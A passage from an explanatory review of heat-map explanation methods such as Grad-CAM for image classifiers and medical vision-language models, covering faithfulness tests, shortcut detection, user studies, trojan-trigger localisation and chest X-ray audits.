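| Correlation between importance and the effect of removal | No consistent trend with accuracy | No consistent trend with accuracy |
| Effect of removing the top concepts, with and without retraining | Not tested | Grows with accuracy in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, stays low in VGG-16 |
| Similarity after weight randomisation (lower is better) | Zero or very small throughout | Rises with accuracy in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt |
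| Change in the map after a slight change to the image | Largest in VGG-16, smallest in ConvNeXt | Small overall, largest in ConvNeXt at high accuracy |
| How concentrated the explanation is | Most in VGG-16, least in ConvNeXt | Hardly varies |

The first two rows both measure faithfulness but give different results for CRAFT. Its explanations became consistently more faithful as accuracy rose in two of the three designs when measured by removal, but showed no consistent increase when measured by correlation. The paper concludes that more complex networks have more faithful explanations, but the difference it reports comes from CRAFT's removal and retraining scores. The paper doesn't establish the same for Grad-CAM.

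Grad-CAM's randomisation scores are almost perfect, but Göller and colleagues conclude that these measures don't suit Grad-CAM, citing the noise problem that Hedström et al. describe. Another possible cause of the high scores is that randomisation leaves the map almost empty. In both the hand-sign and the plant study, Grad-CAM's maps became nearly uniform after the researchers randomised the last stage of the network. A uniform map has no pattern to compare with the original, so a low similarity would be little evidence of whether the original was right.

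The paper's abstract and introduction don't always match its detailed results. The abstract says that the maps of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt become less sensitive to slight changes in the image as training progresses, but the results section reports that sensitivity rises with accuracy. The introduction says that the two models' explanations come to depend more on the learned weights, but the CRAFT scores changed in the opposite direction.

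Some differences between the designs may come from grid size. The training crops were 512 pixels wide, and at that size the last convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16 has 32×32 cells, compared with 16×16 in the other two networks. A finer grid can produce a more concentrated map even if the networks use the same evidence, so VGG-16's lead on that measure may be due more to the position of its last convolution than to how it classifies.

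## What people can and cannot learn from heat maps

Even a faithful heat map helps only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. People often use heat maps to look for shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. People have used them to find several shortcuts in published work, but heat maps have performed much worse in controlled tests.

### Shortcuts that heat maps have exposed

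In a well-known success, heat maps helped researchers improve a classifier that confused female doctors with nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues had trained it on the top 250 image-search results for "doctor" and for "nurse". It did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. After Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, the researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network's test accuracy rose to 90%.

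The improvement supports their diagnosis, although the paper gives the 90% for "a more balanced test set", so the two figures may come from different pictures. The heat maps provided a reason to count the men and women in the training set, but that count would have revealed the imbalance without them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in a model that recognised horses. The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that is not a neural network, and they explained its decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation. On some horse photographs, the heat map was brightest in the bottom-left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags, but nobody had noticed them in the dataset of 9,963 photographs.

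The researchers then cut out the tag, which greatly weakened the "horse" prediction. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The heat map for a neural network trained on the same photographs highlighted the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected that network's prediction. These edits are better evidence than the heat map because they show directly that the tag changes the answer.

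Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was actually responding to the questioner's facial expressions.

The neural network had also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They found it only with spectral relevance analysis, their method of grouping the heat maps for a class by similarity so that a person can examine each group. When they then changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

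For the horse model, the same method found four groups of heat maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. A shortcut that looks like an oddity in one map is easier to recognise when it appears in dozens.

These cases show that heat maps can lead to a real discovery, but not how often they do, because researchers have little reason to report the times they looked at heat maps and missed a shortcut.

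### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal them. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. For each task, the researchers added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

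They confirmed that each network had learned its shortcut by adding the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as a shortcut network if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the shortcut. For a normal network, less than 10% could switch, whatever the signal and class.

The study compared heat maps using SSIM, the image-similarity index from the randomisation tests. It covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. These are some of the results for the tag:

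| Maps compared | Gradient, hands | Guided backpropagation, hands | Gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

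The maps of the shortcut networks resembled the ideal map (first row), but the maps of networks that ignored the tag resembled it almost as much, and for the gradient on dogs they resembled it more. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily mistake a normal network for one that used the tag. Part of the similarity may come from SSIM itself, since it rewards matching blank areas and the ideal map is blank almost everywhere.

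The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. A high value means the two networks' maps look alike, so the user would get no warning. On the researchers' scale, the gradient's values of about 0.4 mean weak similarity, so its maps did change. But a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with. Two normal networks could also have different maps, so a difference wouldn't necessarily mean that one of them uses a shortcut.

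None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the test used images that contained it.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using the classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

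Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested two explanation methods that do not produce heat maps. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Median rating | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
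|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut network. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV could help them because it directly tests a concept's influence on the network, but the user has to think of the concept first.

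People who saw SmoothGrad heat maps gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. This suggests the maps made them more doubtful, which could matter if doubt leads to further checks. But the warning didn't lower the rating any further, so the participants apparently couldn't use the maps to confirm a suspicion.

The planted shortcuts were strong and artificial, and the study tested only one heat-map method with people. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and its full title suggests that some explanations "may be effective". But a measurable difference between two sets of explanations is a weaker result than a person noticing the shortcut.

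To detect a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using an image that contains the suspected cue and making the heat map for the class that the cue predicts. In their example, a hospital tag predicts arthritis, and heat maps of knee images without the tag may show nothing unusual, however many the engineer examines.

### Highlighting an implanted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, made the task easier by assuming that someone already had pictures containing the cue. They implanted trojans, faults that make a network misclassify an image when it contains a particular trigger. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made a ResNet-50 classify it as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

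The heat-map test used four such triggers, each a patch 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing triggers, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They then correlated each map, and the output of a simple edge detector, with the patch's true location.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat the detector slightly on average. Occlusion works well on a single compact patch, but Casper and colleagues caution that it is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

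A low correlation doesn't prove that a map would fail to help someone. The patch covers 8.2% of the image. If a map marked only a tenth of the patch's pixels and nothing else, its correlation with the patch would be about 0.30, yet a person would see at once that it marked the smiley face. The test included Guided Grad-CAM but not ordinary Grad-CAM.

The same paper reports a survey in which 1,000 people saw pictures from feature-synthesis tools instead of heat maps. These tools construct an image that triggers a chosen output. People had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single tool let people succeed more than half the time. Such tools can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the user's images, whereas a heat map can only highlight something in the image it explains. Casper and colleagues note that implanted triggers are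 probably easier to find than real faults, because networks learn them unusually strongly.

### Whether maps help people judge a network

The Grad-CAM paper includes two studies of how people interpret Guided Grad-CAM. In the first, 43 online workers saw explanations for photographs containing two kinds of object and said which object each explanation was for. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. If they had to choose between the two objects, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the better method was only moderately helpful.

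In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so people could tell which network was better even though both made the same predictions.

But the average was already 1.00 with guided backpropagation, which largely redraws the image regardless of the class. People may therefore have preferred VGG-16 for its cleaner-looking pictures, which happened to come from the more accurate of the two networks. The study doesn't show that people would recognise a worse network if it produced cleaner pictures.

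Adebayo and colleagues report that in a study by Alqaraawi and others (2020), heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a network but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Adebayo and colleagues also describe a large study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in which heat maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Casper and colleagues cite the same study as an example of heat maps doing worse than such images on a task.

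A map can also make a mistake look sensible. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to examine photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such explanations are useful to a researcher who already knows that the prediction is wrong, but someone who doesn't know could take them as a sign that the prediction is right.

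### Why a map shows where but not what

A Grad-CAM map adds up the contributions of all the channels in each cell, so it doesn't show how much came from each channel. Suppose a cell over a cat's back gets 5 from a channel that detects stripes and 1 from a channel that detects a curved outline. In another network, the stripes contribute 1 and the outline 5. Both maps show 6 in that cell, but the first network would probably fail on a cat without stripes and the second might not.

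The heat map that Selvaraju and colleagues made for "tiger cat" located the cat, but they write that it left unclear why the network had chosen that particular class. Their Guided Grad-CAM method shows details such as stripes and pointed ears, but it doesn't establish which of them influenced the network's choice.

People often infer which feature a network used from a map that shows only which regions mattered, without noticing that they are doing so. In the doctor-and-nurse example, the maps highlighted faces and hair but did not distinguish gender from age, make-up or hair length. The conclusion about gender also depended on which people the network had misclassified and on the proportions of men and women in the training set. Retraining on a more balanced set further supported this conclusion.

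Sometimes the highlighted location reveals which cue the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network that answered the question "What color is the firehydrant?" about a red hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the bottom of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. This works because the two colours are in different places. If the hydrant were entirely red, a map for "red" couldn't show whether the network used its colour or its shape.

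Other cues have no particular location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner changes the contrast or grain of the whole image, signs of the scanner type appear everywhere, including over the bone. A heat map could then highlight the hip, as a doctor would hope, even if the network was responding to the scanner.

To find out what a network responds to, someone has to change one property at a time, for instance by recolouring an animal without altering its outline. The edits to game-playing agents did something similar inside the agents' networks. CRAFT also narrows the possibilities by producing a separate map for each concept, although a person still has to interpret each concept.

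### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

Medicine is a demanding test for heat maps because a radiologist can mark where a disease is visible and a wrong conclusion can harm a patient. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) report in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that hospital teams and outside reviewers increasingly inspect heat maps before a chest X-ray system goes into use. They warn that a plausible map can accompany an incorrect prediction.

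Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared how well seven heat-map methods and radiologists located ten conditions, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* reports that the maps consistently did worse than the radiologists. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study with Saporta and Matthew Lungren, said the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

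As in other localisation tests, a heat map that misses the lesion could be wrong about what the network used, or the network could have used something other than the lesion, such as a tube that doctors insert only after making the diagnosis. Either way, the map misleads a doctor who relies on it to find the lesion.

The size of a lesion also matters. One cell of a 7×7 grid covers about 2% of the image, and a small nodule can cover much less. *XBench* (2025) tested seven models that learn from X-rays or photographs paired with text, across 36 findings and 12,601 cases. Training on chest X-rays improved localisation for large, well-defined findings, but the models still did poorly on small lesions and on diffuse or overlapping ones.

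### The Hyderabad audit

In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested whether such maps are any better than knowing where a disease usually appears. They examined MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, which are vision-language models rather than plain convolutional classifiers. Such models combine an image-processing network with a language model that writes text. Their heat maps came from attention, which has the weaknesses described for vision transformers, so the results don't carry over directly to Grad-CAM.

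The Russian technology site iXBT describes the audit in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). The researchers compared the models' maps with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and on additional patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped the markings best, followed by those of MedGemma and the two LLaVA models. The researchers also tested simple templates made from the average location of each finding. On typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. The maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed a clear dependence on the patient's own image only in unusual cases, where the finding was not in its average position.

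An average score can hide this difference. Suppose 90 of 100 patients are typical, and a template and a model both score 0.6 on them. On the other 10, the template scores 0.1 and the model 0.5. Their overall averages, 0.55 and 0.59, are close, even though the model does far better on the atypical patients. The blob in the centre of every photograph showed the same weakness in ImageNet tests.

*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in models prompted to locate findings without heat maps. GPT-4 did well on conditions with a fixed anatomical location but poorly on those that can appear in different places.

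The New Indian Express reports that the Hyderabad researchers also found the models were worse at locating disease without diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, a doctor can't treat the map as independent confirmation of the diagnosis, because a model that wrongly diagnosed an enlarged heart could still highlight the heart.

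Two radiologists then rated the maps in a study of 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's had overlapped the marked regions better. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. This explanation is reasonable, but two readers are too few to establish a general preference. Radiologists can differ considerably even on the diagnosis. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three readers scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3% on a set of 80 cases.

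Neither overlap nor the radiologists' ratings show whether a model needed the highlighted region, or the image at all. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested this by covering parts of the X-ray, including the region relevant to the question. It found that models often relied on cues in the question, and models given only text could be about as accurate as those also given the image. After rescaling, such a model's attention map can still have a bright spot even if the image had little or no effect on the answer.

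One partial remedy is to remove the attention a model gives a region regardless of the question. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) does this by adjusting each attention map against the map for the prompt "Write a general description of the image". The adjusted map relates more closely to the question, but it still shows attention, so checking whether the answer depended on a region requires changing that region and running the model again.
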